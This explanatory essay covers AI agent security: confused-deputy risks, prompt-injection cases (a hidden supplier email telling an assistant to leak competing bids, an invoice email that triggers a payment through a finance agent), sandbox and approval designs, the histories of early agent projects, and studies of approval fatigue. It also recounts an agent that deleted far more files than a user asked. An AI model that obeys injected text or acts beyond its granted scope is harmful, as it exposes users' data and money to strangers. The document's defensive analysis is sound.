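A program started from a user's account can normally access whatever that account can. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects this danger to Norm Hardy's 1988 description of the confused deputy. In his example, a compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A customer named that file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. In Hardy's words, such a program "serves two masters and carries some authority from each."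 A coding agent similarly takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whatever web page or tool description it retrieved last, and it acts on both through the same account, passwords and network connection.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer was not allowed to write to the billing file, so they would have had no token to hand over. If agents worked this way, a request hidden in an email would carry no authority.

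The problem gets worse when agents pass work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, which the agent hands to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the order. The service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. *DelegateGuard* (2026) calls this fault "delegation without attenuation", meaning that a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long.

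Limiting an agent to its user's access would sometimes be an improvement. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company assistant for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant can, because it also does administrative work. It should have applied the employee's permissions. A user's access is a sensible upper limit for an agent, even if it is far too much for most tasks.

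Ordinary programs also inherit their users' access. A text editor runs with all its user's permissions, and people tolerate this because they can largely predict what it will do. The remedies are old too, and *DelegateGuard* describes its own mechanisms that way. Inheritance explains why an agent has so much access by default, but not why nobody restricted it.

### Permitted actions that serve someone else

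Even exact permissions can fail to express what a user wants. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload finished software to a company's server. An access rule can only allow or refuse access to the key, but the user wants the agent to send the key to that server and nowhere else.

Information-flow control, an established security technique, labels each piece of data and updates the labels as programs copy and combine the data. But nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of a language model's input shaped a given output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

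Instructions and data reach the model in one stream, and developers have tried to train models to give priority to the system's instructions, then the user's, then text from tools. If a model follows this order 99% of the time, an attacker can still search for inputs that fall in the other 1%. Even a model that always followed it could be manipulated. A tool's description might include a sample command with the attacker's address in it, and the model could copy the address without following any instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model acting on data must produce outputs that reflect the data.

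Network rules leave a similar gap, so Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) recommends treating access to a site as permission to use everything the site offers, including uploads.

The difficulty most specific to language models is that a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following. This problem remains unsolved, but it is a poor excuse for omitting containment, because it makes limits enforced outside the model more valuable.

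### Who gains and who pays

A developer who removes a control gets a faster product immediately, and a user who switches off approval prompts saves time right away. Any harm comes later, if at all, and may fall on someone else, such as a customer whose records leak. Several recent works on the economics of agents contain similar arguments about checking, liability or competition, but applying them to sandboxes is an inference.

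Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having agents do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. In their model, as this gap widens, it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, because the firms keep the gains and spread the risk over everyone else. Verification includes auditing an agent's behaviour, so the model applies fairly directly to monitoring. It applies less well to a sandbox, which needs little human attention for each action once it is set up.

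*Delegation Rights* (2026) puts the cost to outsiders into a formula. When an agent uses a person's account on an online platform, the expected cost to the platform and third parties is

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

where i is the investment on the agent's side, ρ₀ is the cost with no such investment, and ρ₁ measures how well the investment reduces risk. Suppose ρ₀ is $100,000 and ρ₁ is 1. One unit of investment lowers the cost to $50,000, and three units lower it to $25,000. An agent's maker who pays none of this cost has no financial reason to count the savings, and will invest only as far as the product itself becomes more valuable.

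It is difficult to make the responsible party pay when several parties contributed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a purchasing agent that places bad orders after reading a misleading page. The seller's page, the search that found it, the model, the permission to order and the infrequent reviews all contributed. The agent repeats the mistake until someone notices, whereas a clerk who misread the page would make one bad order. The losses can reach rival sellers, or workers if the product is safety-critical, none of whom agreed to let an agent place orders.

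Competition may also discourage developers from using safety checks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that these checks can raise an agent's computing costs and slow it down, which puts it at a disadvantage against agents without them. Developers may grow used to lax security too. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who borrows the idea in the title from Diane Vaughan. The idea is that organisations that relax a safety rule and get away with it begin to treat the relaxed version as normal. Willison worried that few people would care about prompt injection until it caused conspicuous economic harm.

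The incentive argument is weakest for someone running a coding agent on a personal laptop, who loses their own files if it goes wrong. It is stronger where an agent handles other people's data. If the argument is right, companies should also isolate agents carefully when their own systems are at risk, and there is some support for this. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic says is meant to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers separated from one another. But a technical explanation fits equally well. An agent on a company's server starts without access to the user's computer, so isolating it removes little of the access it had.

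### Splitting the agent into parts

Zhang and colleagues believe the 1975 principles do apply to agents if designers stop treating the agent as a single program. In their design, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it creates a short-lived agent that receives only the data the task needs and is discarded afterwards. A filter checks every message between the short-lived agent and the outside world. If a hostile website takes over the short-lived agent, the attacker has access to only a small amount of data for a short time.

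This moves the problem of unknown tasks to the component that decides what data a task needs. Zhang and colleagues concede that fixed, hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate as plans change, so their component learns its policy by balancing privacy against task success. Because a learned policy can make mistakes, they place a filter with fixed rules behind it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what an agent can do, so that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. The strictest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent built this way could, for example, send a customer a link to their last order.

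"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and it recommends building agents for specific applications. Limiting a coding agent to trusted documentation and code would, in the paper's assessment, make it significantly less usable. In the safest design it describes, the agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without explanations or examples. The paper still recommends that every agent run its actions in a sandbox as far as possible. It supports the view that strong guarantees were out of reach for the general agents many developers wanted to build, but it gives no reason to omit ordinary containment.

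### An email assistant that reads everything and writes to few

Email assistants combine most of these difficulties, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several ways to design them. Suppose a purchasing manager tells the assistant, "Let the supplier know when we'll pay invoice 1182." The date could be anywhere in the mailbox, so the assistant needs to search all of it, but it needs to write only to the supplier. Suppose also that the supplier's last email contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to find the competing bids and include them in its reply.

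With the manager's full access, the assistant could send the bids to anyone. The harness could limit it to replying to the supplier, but here the supplier is the attacker. Limiting it to messaging colleagues would prevent the reply, but hidden text might still get it to ask a colleague to approve a payment.

The manager could review each message before it goes out. This is easy enough at a desk but much harder by voice on a phone. Even a careful reader may miss data encoded in characters the screen does not display.

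A fixed plan helps more. Before opening any email, the assistant commits to searching the mailbox, drafting one reply and sending it to the supplier. The hidden text can no longer make the assistant send a second message or delete anything, but it can still affect what the assistant searches for and what the reply contains.

The next step is to use two models. A privileged model makes the plan and calls the tools but never reads an email. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. It returns its draft under a label such as "reply 1", and the privileged model can use that label to send the draft without seeing the contents. The draft may still include the bids if they were in the quarantined model's input.

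The designer can prevent that by combining these ideas. The privileged model takes its search terms from the manager's request and searches only for messages from the accounts department that mention invoice 1182. The quarantined model receives those few messages and can return only a date, which ordinary software inserts into a prepared sentence. The assistant can still search the whole mailbox, but the bids never reach the model that supplies the answer. Hidden text in those messages can, at worst, produce a wrong date.

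The secure version is less flexible. It works because the manager specified the task and the designer anticipated the form of the answer. If the manager had only said "answer this email", the search would have had to depend on the supplier's text, and the answer might not have fitted a prepared sentence.

### Can a sandboxed agent be useful?

In *Agent Sandboxes Are a Public Beach*, Jason Rebholz (2026), whose company sells security for agents, calls running agents in a sandbox "completely useless" as a best practice, because it does not make them both secure and useful. An agent is only as useful as the access it has, and Rebholz doubts that a sandbox still counts as one once it is connected to a company's data and online services. Rebholz admits disabling security settings in Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, because the agent could not connect to anything.

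Much of the essay criticises the permissive defaults of Claude Code's sandbox, especially the option to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* confirms those defaults but adds that users can disable that option.

According to sarahbmyers in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal make the objection more generally. They hold that a system is an agent because of its autonomy and access to data, so restricting these makes it something other than an agent.

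Anthropic replies that firm limits make more autonomy possible, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable outside its boundary can work without someone approving each step. The company reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether the agent finished as many tasks or did them as well. Anthropic also acknowledges that coding agents are of limited use without the user's files, command line and network, and that the temporary container behind claude.ai restricts both how much damage the agent can do and how much it can achieve.

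The two sides are largely describing different kinds of work. Fixing a failing test takes place mostly within one folder, and a sandbox around that folder restricts little of the work and avoids many permission prompts. Managing a mailbox or a customer database means acting on outside accounts, so the designer has to give the agent access to the very accounts where it could do harm. Rebholz is right that a sandbox offers little protection there. Safety then depends on how much each connection permits, and Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can change it. Rebholz still recommends that companies find their agents, assess what each can reach, set limits and monitor them.

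### Difficulties and motives

These arguments cannot establish what developers were thinking, because a team that spent months on task-specific permissions before giving up could release the same product as a team that never considered them. Incentives are just as hard to see from outside, since a company that skips a control to save money may describe the decision in the same words as one that skips it because users need the access. What developers wrote at the time and how quickly they added controls once these were cheap and available are better evidence of their reasons than the difficulty of the problem.

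## What the first agent developers shipped and the reasons they gave

Two products introduced about a week apart in March 2023 let language models run code they had written. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, an add-on to ChatGPT, on 23 March, and ran the code in a sandbox on its own servers. Auto-GPT, a free program by Toran Bruce Richards, appeared at the end of the month. It ran on the user's computer, and its main safeguard was an approval prompt. Both products used OpenAI's models, so the choice of model does little to explain why only one had a sandbox.

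### Code Interpreter's closed environment

OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, describes a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space. The environment lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit. Users could upload files and download the results, but the code could not reach the internet.

OpenAI called proper sandboxing the "primary consideration" when connecting a model to a programming language, because generated code might otherwise have unintended real-world effects. It acknowledged that blocking internet access made the tool less capable, but considered the restriction "the right initial tradeoff."

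The web browser OpenAI announced the same day could fetch pages but not submit forms, which ruled out most transactions. It ran in a service separate from the rest of the company's infrastructure. Fetching a page can still do harm, because the requested address can contain stolen data, and OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction left some risk.

Even OpenAI contained third-party plugins less strictly than generated code, although the plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, had much wider reach. According to New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes*, automation company Zapier's plugin connected ChatGPT to some 5,000 apps, including Gmail. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails. The company responded by restricting risky behaviour and releasing plugins gradually through a waiting list.

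### Auto-GPT and its continuous mode

Auto-GPT took a goal from the user and let GPT-4 choose the steps, such as searching the web, saving files or starting further copies of the model. On 1 April, two days after the date on the project's demo video, Richards announced that Auto-GPT could also write and run Python scripts. Richards said in the post, which Gizmodo reproduced, that this would allow it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve".

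In the manual of 9 April, Auto-GPT's developers told users to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to let the program continue. A setting called continuous mode removed this step. The developers did not recommend using it and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise." The command to turn on continuous mode came directly below the warning. In a disclaimer further down, users agreed to assume all risks, including data loss and system failure, and to cover the developers' costs if anyone made a claim against them.

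In a slightly later April version, Auto-GPT's developers recommended a virtual machine for tasks that needed high security. They put this advice under the heading for a mode meant for people without GPT-4 access, where a reader worried about security was unlikely to look.

These warnings covered the agent's own mistakes but not attackers, much as the designers Anderson criticised in 1972 had planned for accidents in a "benign environment." The risk of attack was already public. On 14 April, Willison (2023) doubted in *Prompt injection* that developers were taking the problem seriously enough. Quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, Willison said Auto-GPT and ChatGPT plugins turn prompt injection into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" because they let a model's output trigger real tools.

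The Auto-GPT project added protections over the following months. A later 2023 manual explained how to run the whole program in a Docker container that shared only a workspace folder with the host, although this remained optional. *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, shows that by July Auto-GPT ran some generated code in a temporary container even when the main program ran directly on the user's machine. Version 0.4.3 fixed a flaw in that arrangement.

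In a later manual, AutoGPT's developers said the agent could access only files in its workspace folder by default. They advised users to lift this limit only inside a container or virtual machine. Continuous mode was still available, now marked "NOT recommended", with an option to cap the number of steps. The program also kept logs, which the developers asked users to attach to bug reports. The manual doesn't describe any monitor that could have stopped an unattended run.

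By then the team also knew about attackers. Richards and Naihin (2023) gave a talk with a colleague, *The Future of Work*, at the AI Engineer Summit. Silen Naihin, a founding engineer, described prompt injection as a problem that "will always be there". Naihin also described a user who had asked an open-source agent to delete one type of file from a single folder. The agent deleted every file of that type on the laptop. The speakers announced that the project had reached 150,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and that Redpoint Ventures had invested $12 million.

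### LangChain, AutoGen and Open Interpreter

LangChain is a library that developers use to connect models to data and tools. Some of its early components ran code that the model had written. In a post of 31 July 2023, LangChain (2023) explained that running this code could delete data or files, through a model's mistake or prompt injection. The team moved every component with an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities into a separate package, *langchain_experimental*.

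This helped developers who needed only the rest of the library, since they no longer installed the risky parts. Developers who installed the experimental package still got those parts, for which the team announced no sandbox. The team also hoped to add new experiments faster, because it had been "slow to accept" some while everything was in one package.

Microsoft's AutoGen lets several agents work together by exchanging messages. In a typical setup, one agent writes code and another runs it. Code execution was on by default, and until version 0.2.8 in January 2024, the code ran directly on users' machines unless they had put AutoGen in a container. AutoGen's developers admitted that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk.

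From version 0.2.8, AutoGen ran generated code in a Docker container by default and shut the container down afterwards. If Docker was not running, AutoGen stopped with an error, consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Users could switch back to local execution, for one agent or all of them, by changing one setting. The container protected the user's files better than it controlled the network. In the developers' example, the task is to chart NVIDIA and Tesla share prices, which requires the code to go online.

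Open Interpreter, another open-source project from 2023, adapted the idea of Code Interpreter to run on the user's own computer. It asked for approval before running code unless the user started it with an option that turned this off. Its developers told people who chose that option to "watch Open Interpreter like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the window. They also suggested using a more isolated online environment.

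Open Interpreter could run code in a container, but its developers described this support as experimental. Open Interpreter's *SAFE MODE* describes another experimental option, which scanned generated code for vulnerabilities and was off by default. Willison (2024) tried the program in November 2024 and reported in *open-interpreter* that it still asked for permission and then ran code directly on the computer. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes the current version as a modified copy of OpenAI's Codex that uses an operating-system sandbox. The "--yolo" option removes both the sandbox and the permission prompts.

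### Whose machine bore the risk

OpenAI had good reasons of its own to confine the code that Code Interpreter ran, besides the one it gave. Code that escaped the sandbox would have reached OpenAI's servers, and perhaps other customers' files. Any attack it launched on a website would have come from OpenAI's network. By contrast, if Auto-GPT deleted the wrong folder, the user lost the files, and the developers had already disclaimed responsibility.

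OpenAI could also provide a sandbox more easily because it ran the service. It could build one environment, test it and update it for everyone, while Auto-GPT's contributors had to support several operating systems on computers they had never seen. They also had far less money. OpenAI credited more than fifty people in its announcement, while Auto-GPT's manual asked for donations because a full day of development could cost $20 in model fees.

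AutoGen's history suggests that a lack of resources was not the whole explanation. Microsoft could have paid for a container feature, but AutoGen ran code on users' machines for months before it used a container by default. A research project may get little help from the rest of a large company, but AutoGen still resembled the volunteer projects in where its code ran and in its defaults.

OpenAI also gave up less by using a sandbox, since Code Interpreter, like Claude on claude.ai, had no access to the user's computer to begin with. The block on internet access is harder to explain this way, because it made the product visibly worse. OpenAI accepted that loss, which suggests that it took the risk seriously, whether it was mainly concerned about the public or its own servers.

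### What OpenAI recommended in December 2023

By the end of the year OpenAI had published general advice on agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices and noted that developers already used many of them in some form. The paper shows what a leading developer considered sensible while AutoGen still ran code locally by default, but it appeared nine months after Auto-GPT, so it can't show what Richards knew in March.

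Shavit and colleagues recommended that people approve important actions, such as large payments, and that developers rule out some actions entirely. An agent could also pause at intervals until a person had reviewed its work and allowed it to continue. They suggested strong network controls, so that an agent could interact with the outside world only through monitored channels. Sandboxes could help keep agents from getting around these controls, especially during development, when nobody yet knows what a new system can do. But they doubted that existing sandboxes would contain a highly capable agent.

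They expected that approval could become a "rubber stamp" if a person had to approve many actions and had little time to consider each one. They therefore also proposed a ledger of everything the agent had done, so that people could review more actions without slowing the agent down. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. A second AI system could check the agent's reasoning and actions when people had no time to. Users should always be able to shut the agent down.

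Shavit and colleagues noted that having the same model check everything an agent writes can double the cost of running the models, and warned that companies competing on price might cut back on monitoring. They also described a software company that lets agents write code without supervision because it believes a rival is doing so, even though every firm in the market would prefer to go more slowly.

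The paper also distinguishes between the party that develops the model, the party that builds and operates the system around it, and the party that uses it. OpenAI had the first two roles with Code Interpreter. With Auto-GPT, the second role was split between the volunteers who wrote the harness and each user who operated it. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for any uncompensated harm. Auto-GPT's disclaimer did assign that responsibility, but to the user, who was the least likely to understand the program.

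### Six reasons in the developers' own words

The reasons in these documents fall into six types.

| Reason | Where developers gave it |
|---|---|
| The product is experimental | Auto-GPT's manual: "just an experiment". LangChain's post: the library "started off as highly experimental" |
| Protection takes effort to set up | AutoGen's announcement, by implication: an easy way out for people trying the tool for the first time |
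| Restrictions make the agent less useful | Open Interpreter's manual: running locally "overcomes these limitations". Richards and Naihin's talk: agents "will need root access" |
| The user should decide | AutoGen's announcement: "not everyone is concerned about this" |
| A person approves each action | Open Interpreter's safety page: confirmation "can prevent a lot of accidents" |
| The model refuses dangerous commands | Open Interpreter's safety page: the model's alignment is a primary safety mechanism |

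Calling a program experimental is a fair excuse for missing features but a poor one for missing isolation, which matters most when nobody knows how the program will behave. Open Interpreter's developers recognised this in a later project for voice-controlled devices, telling people to run it only on devices "without sensitive information or access to paid services" until a stable version appeared. Auto-GPT's developers were less consistent. Their April manual called the program an experiment, but opened by describing software that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth" and invited anyone who succeeded with it in a real business to share the results.

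The effort of setting up a sandbox is probably the most believable reason, although none of the developers stated it outright. AutoGen's users had to either install Docker and keep it running or change a setting. Auto-GPT's manual was written for people who might not know how to open a command window, and an extra installation could easily have put them off. But its developers were willing to ask some users to install Docker. The manual told them to do so if they wanted to store the agent's memory in a particular database, months before the developers used a container to confine the agent's code.

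Open Interpreter's developers promoted its usefulness. They listed the restrictions of OpenAI's Code Interpreter, including a 100 MB upload limit and a two-minute runtime limit, and offered local execution with full internet access as the solution. Ecosyste.ms' *Local-Code-Interpreter* preserves the description of a smaller project whose developer also presented running code locally as an answer to the limits of OpenAI's online sandbox.

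Most of those limits were specific to OpenAI's service, and a different sandbox could avoid them. On 1 August 2023, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) advertised a hosted sandbox with internet access, in which an agent could run any terminal command. This is a vendor's description, but it shows that developers could already get internet access and isolation together. A hosted sandbox could not give an agent direct access to the user's own files and applications. Someone who wanted subtitles on a folder of videos would have had to upload the videos or share the folder with a local container.

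Naihin went further and argued for root access, meaning full administrative control of a computer, on the grounds that agents need the same access as people to do the same work. This came right after the story of the deleted files, so Naihin knew the danger. But the talk's main examples were filling in a spreadsheet of sales leads, answering email and developing apps, none of which obviously requires control of the whole machine. The first two require a browser and an email account, and a developer can do much of the third inside one project folder.

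AutoGen's developers made the best case for user choice. They wanted people to know that code would run locally and to think about the consequences before allowing it. This argument supports the default introduced in January 2024 but counts against the earlier one, because beginners who accepted the earlier default had made no decision about containers. The argument is also stronger when users risk only their own files than when an agent can send emails or change a shared database.

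Human approval gave Auto-GPT and Open Interpreter some protection, especially against obvious accidents. It depended on users reading and understanding what they approved, and research on Android permissions had already cast doubt on whether they would. Auto-GPT soon let users authorise a series of commands at once by entering a number, so someone who allowed the next ten approved most of them before the model had generated them. Later developers cited users' fatigue with approval prompts as a reason to remove them.

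Open Interpreter's developers also relied on the model's refusals. For example, they said GPT-4 would refuse to run a command that erases the entire disk. They conceded that this offered less protection with models that people ran on their own computers, some of which had little training to refuse such commands. Refusals also don't help when the model misunderstands which folder to delete, or when an attacker's request looks like an ordinary part of the task, and containment is meant for these cases.

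### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

The developers did not write these documents only to explain their decisions. Auto-GPT's disclaimer was meant to protect its developers from legal claims, and calling the program an experiment helped with that whether or not this view of it had influenced the design. Open Interpreter's manual was partly an advertisement, so its developers presented the lack of a sandbox as freedom. OpenAI also had an interest in describing its product as safe, but its design matched the description.

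Some developers also gave their reasons late, and people who explain a past decision tend to make it sound more deliberate than it was. LangChain's team explained its earlier choices in July 2023, after outsiders had recorded vulnerabilities in its components. AutoGen's developers explained why they were changing the default, but not why they had chosen the old one.

Developers may never have made a decision about isolation. A program can run code on its own computer with very little extra work, whereas a container needs a system image, a shared folder and some way to return the results. A developer who never thought about isolation would therefore end up running code locally. The warnings in the manuals show that developers knew about some of the danger, but not that anyone weighed the benefits of a sandbox against the work of setting it up and rejected it.

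The documents don't mention commercial motives, but few developers would announce that they had left out a protection to release sooner. Commercial pressure was still easy to see. On the day OpenAI announced plugins, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the feature might wipe out or launch a thousand startups. Auto-GPT's rapid growth and its $12 million show how much attention a working agent could attract, but the money came after the April design, so it can't have caused that design. Shavit and colleagues described competitive pressure as a general risk, without accusing any particular developer.

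What developers did later is a better test of their reasons. Auto-GPT began running some code in containers within about four months, and AutoGen made containers the default. Developers who thought sandboxes made agents useless would probably have resisted these changes. Docker had existed since 2013, so neither project had been waiting for the technology. Their behaviour fits the explanation that developers had put off sandboxing because it took work and seemed less urgent than other features. Open Interpreter had earlier praised unrestricted local access but later accepted a sandbox. If it got that sandbox by adopting Codex's code, it fits this explanation too, because another company had already done the work.

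Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the options to switch protection off, because all three projects kept such an option after adopting a sandbox. Their developers evidently believed that some users would want to work without one. By 2026 the large AI laboratories were giving their own reasons for missing controls, but these concerned much more capable agents, which often ran on the laboratories' own systems.

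## What audits and usage records show about deployed agents

Researchers have audited what companies disclose about their agents, and the makers of coding agents have published figures on how people respond to approval prompts. These sources provide some evidence of how common missing controls were and what users did with the controls they had, which can't be learned from the reasons developers gave. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it covers products that are more mature than those of 2023 and come mostly from larger companies.

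### How the AI Agent Index chose its agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates they had found using AI research tools. Each agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer. It also had to be prominent, for example by attracting 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

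The last condition excluded many coding tools. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for work other than coding, while GitHub Copilot did not. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and AutoGPT were also left out. The final list had 12 chat products, 13 platforms on which businesses build agents, and 5 agents that operate a browser or a device.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They read documentation and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. On 12 December 2025, they sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded, but only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments. The holidays may have kept some companies from replying. Staufer and colleagues suggest that the response rate fell from the first edition because the earlier list included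 academic projects, whose developers replied more readily.

### What the Index recorded

The table shows how many of the 30 agents had public documentation of each item.

| Control or disclosure | Agents |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Detailed trace of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Summary of its reasoning, without a detailed trace | 6 |
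| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The nine agents with documented sandboxing were mainly command-line tools and browser agents. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no containment. This may be partly because a coding agent can run any command, whereas many business agents update customer records through fixed connections. Staufer and colleagues describe the narrow reach of HubSpot's Breeze agents as a "natural sandbox". This narrow reach limits the harm to outsiders, but an agent that makes a mistake could still damage the customer's own records.

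Containment also varied widely among agents that act on websites for their users. ChatGPT Agent worked in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, with limited network access, and asked for approval before steps such as a purchase. Perplexity's Comet browser did not ask for approval once the user had given it a task, and the researchers found no documentation of any containment.

For many business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. They report that 12 of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who reached a usage limit. But this field also covers ordinary statistics, such as how much of the model's context a Claude Code user has used, so the 12 agents did not necessarily lack a security monitor. More worryingly, four agents that could run on their own, including those from IBM and n8n, had no documented way to stop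 them.

A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks and the tests it has undergone. Staufer and colleagues list four agents as having their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, and the entry for Claude Code cites the card for the Opus 4.5 model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and all of those except the four named above disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent.

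In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticizes many developers for documenting the model but saying little about the agent they built on it. The sandbox and the permission rules are part of the harness, the software around the model, so a report on the model alone can't show whether they exist.

### What an empty entry means

The researchers wrote "None found" where they had found no public information about a control, and "None" where they could confirm it was absent. A company marked "None found" might still isolate its agents carefully but not describe how, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. For hosted products, the researchers also looked for details of containment beyond the company's general infrastructure, so a business platform that relied on ordinary cloud isolation might have an empty entry.

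This makes the Index a poor test of the argument that companies confine agents best when their own servers are at risk. Many of the business platforms run on the developer's servers, so they should be strongly isolated if the argument is right, but the descriptions needed to check this are missing.

The count of nine can also overstate how widely sandboxes are used. The Index lists Claude Code as having a sandbox, although users have to turn it on. Only usage data can show how many people have a documented control running.

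Comparison with the first edition doesn't show a trend either. That edition covered 67 agents in 2024 and used broader selection criteria. Staufer and colleagues kept only nine of its fields unchanged and added 16. In both editions, developers disclosed little about safety, but a fall in a count between editions could be due to the change in selection criteria alone.

Some products have changed since the snapshot. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's command line and web-fetching tool by default, and blocks network requests unless the user permits them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents and found that Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt worked in their default modes, but that shell commands went unchecked when users bypassed permissions.

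### Flaws in the code of agent frameworks

Auditors can learn more from source code than from a company's documentation. In 2023 Liu and colleagues searched for flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on someone else's computer. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that they found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks for building language-model applications. Twelve allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read or write files. The researchers also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. An attacker could exploit these flaws through prompt injection to run code on the application's server.

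These results fit the early history of LangChain and AutoGen, whose developers let model-written code run with little isolation. The results don't show how much damage an attacker could have done in each case. The same flaw is far less serious in a temporary container with no passwords than on a server that holds customer data.

Later researchers had many more vulnerabilities to study. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 entries from the public vulnerability catalogue and classed only 98 as specific to language models, with the rest being ordinary software flaws. More than half of the 98 involved the handling of resources such as model files and prompt templates. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether models could repair a narrower set of 116 vulnerabilities.

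The larger totals do not show that the typical application became less safe, because developers released far more software after 2023, more people searched it for flaws, and each group of researchers defined its subject differently. Establishing a trend would require repeated tests on comparable applications. Still, a large share of the flaws were ordinary ones that developers already knew how to look for, which weakens the excuse that agents were too new for existing security practice.

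### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic says the problem appeared within weeks of the product's launch. Its usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts.

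Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they don't accept everything the agent shows them. But a plan gives a user much more to disagree with than a single command does. Someone may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature, without thinking about security.

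Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it treats the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, exactly one of which is for a command that would cause serious harm.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful prompt | Refuses | Approves |
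| Harmless prompts approved | 930 | 929 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 69 | 70 |
| Total approved | 930 | 930 |

Two developers can each approve 93% of an agent's permission prompts even if only one of them refused the harmful command. Developers may refuse harmless commands for many ordinary reasons, such as a test that takes an hour or an agent that has misunderstood the task. A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean less care, since a developer who refused only the harmful prompt would approve 99.9%.

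To distinguish the two developers, researchers need to know which prompts were dangerous and how each developer responded to them. They could also compare how long people spend on dangerous and routine prompts, or check whether people refuse dangerous commands less often as a session goes on. Planting dangerous prompts is much quicker than searching for them in ordinary records, which contain few. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, researchers would have to collect 50,000 prompts to get 50 dangerous ones, and someone would have to identify those 50.

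### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in, for example, how quickly they worked.

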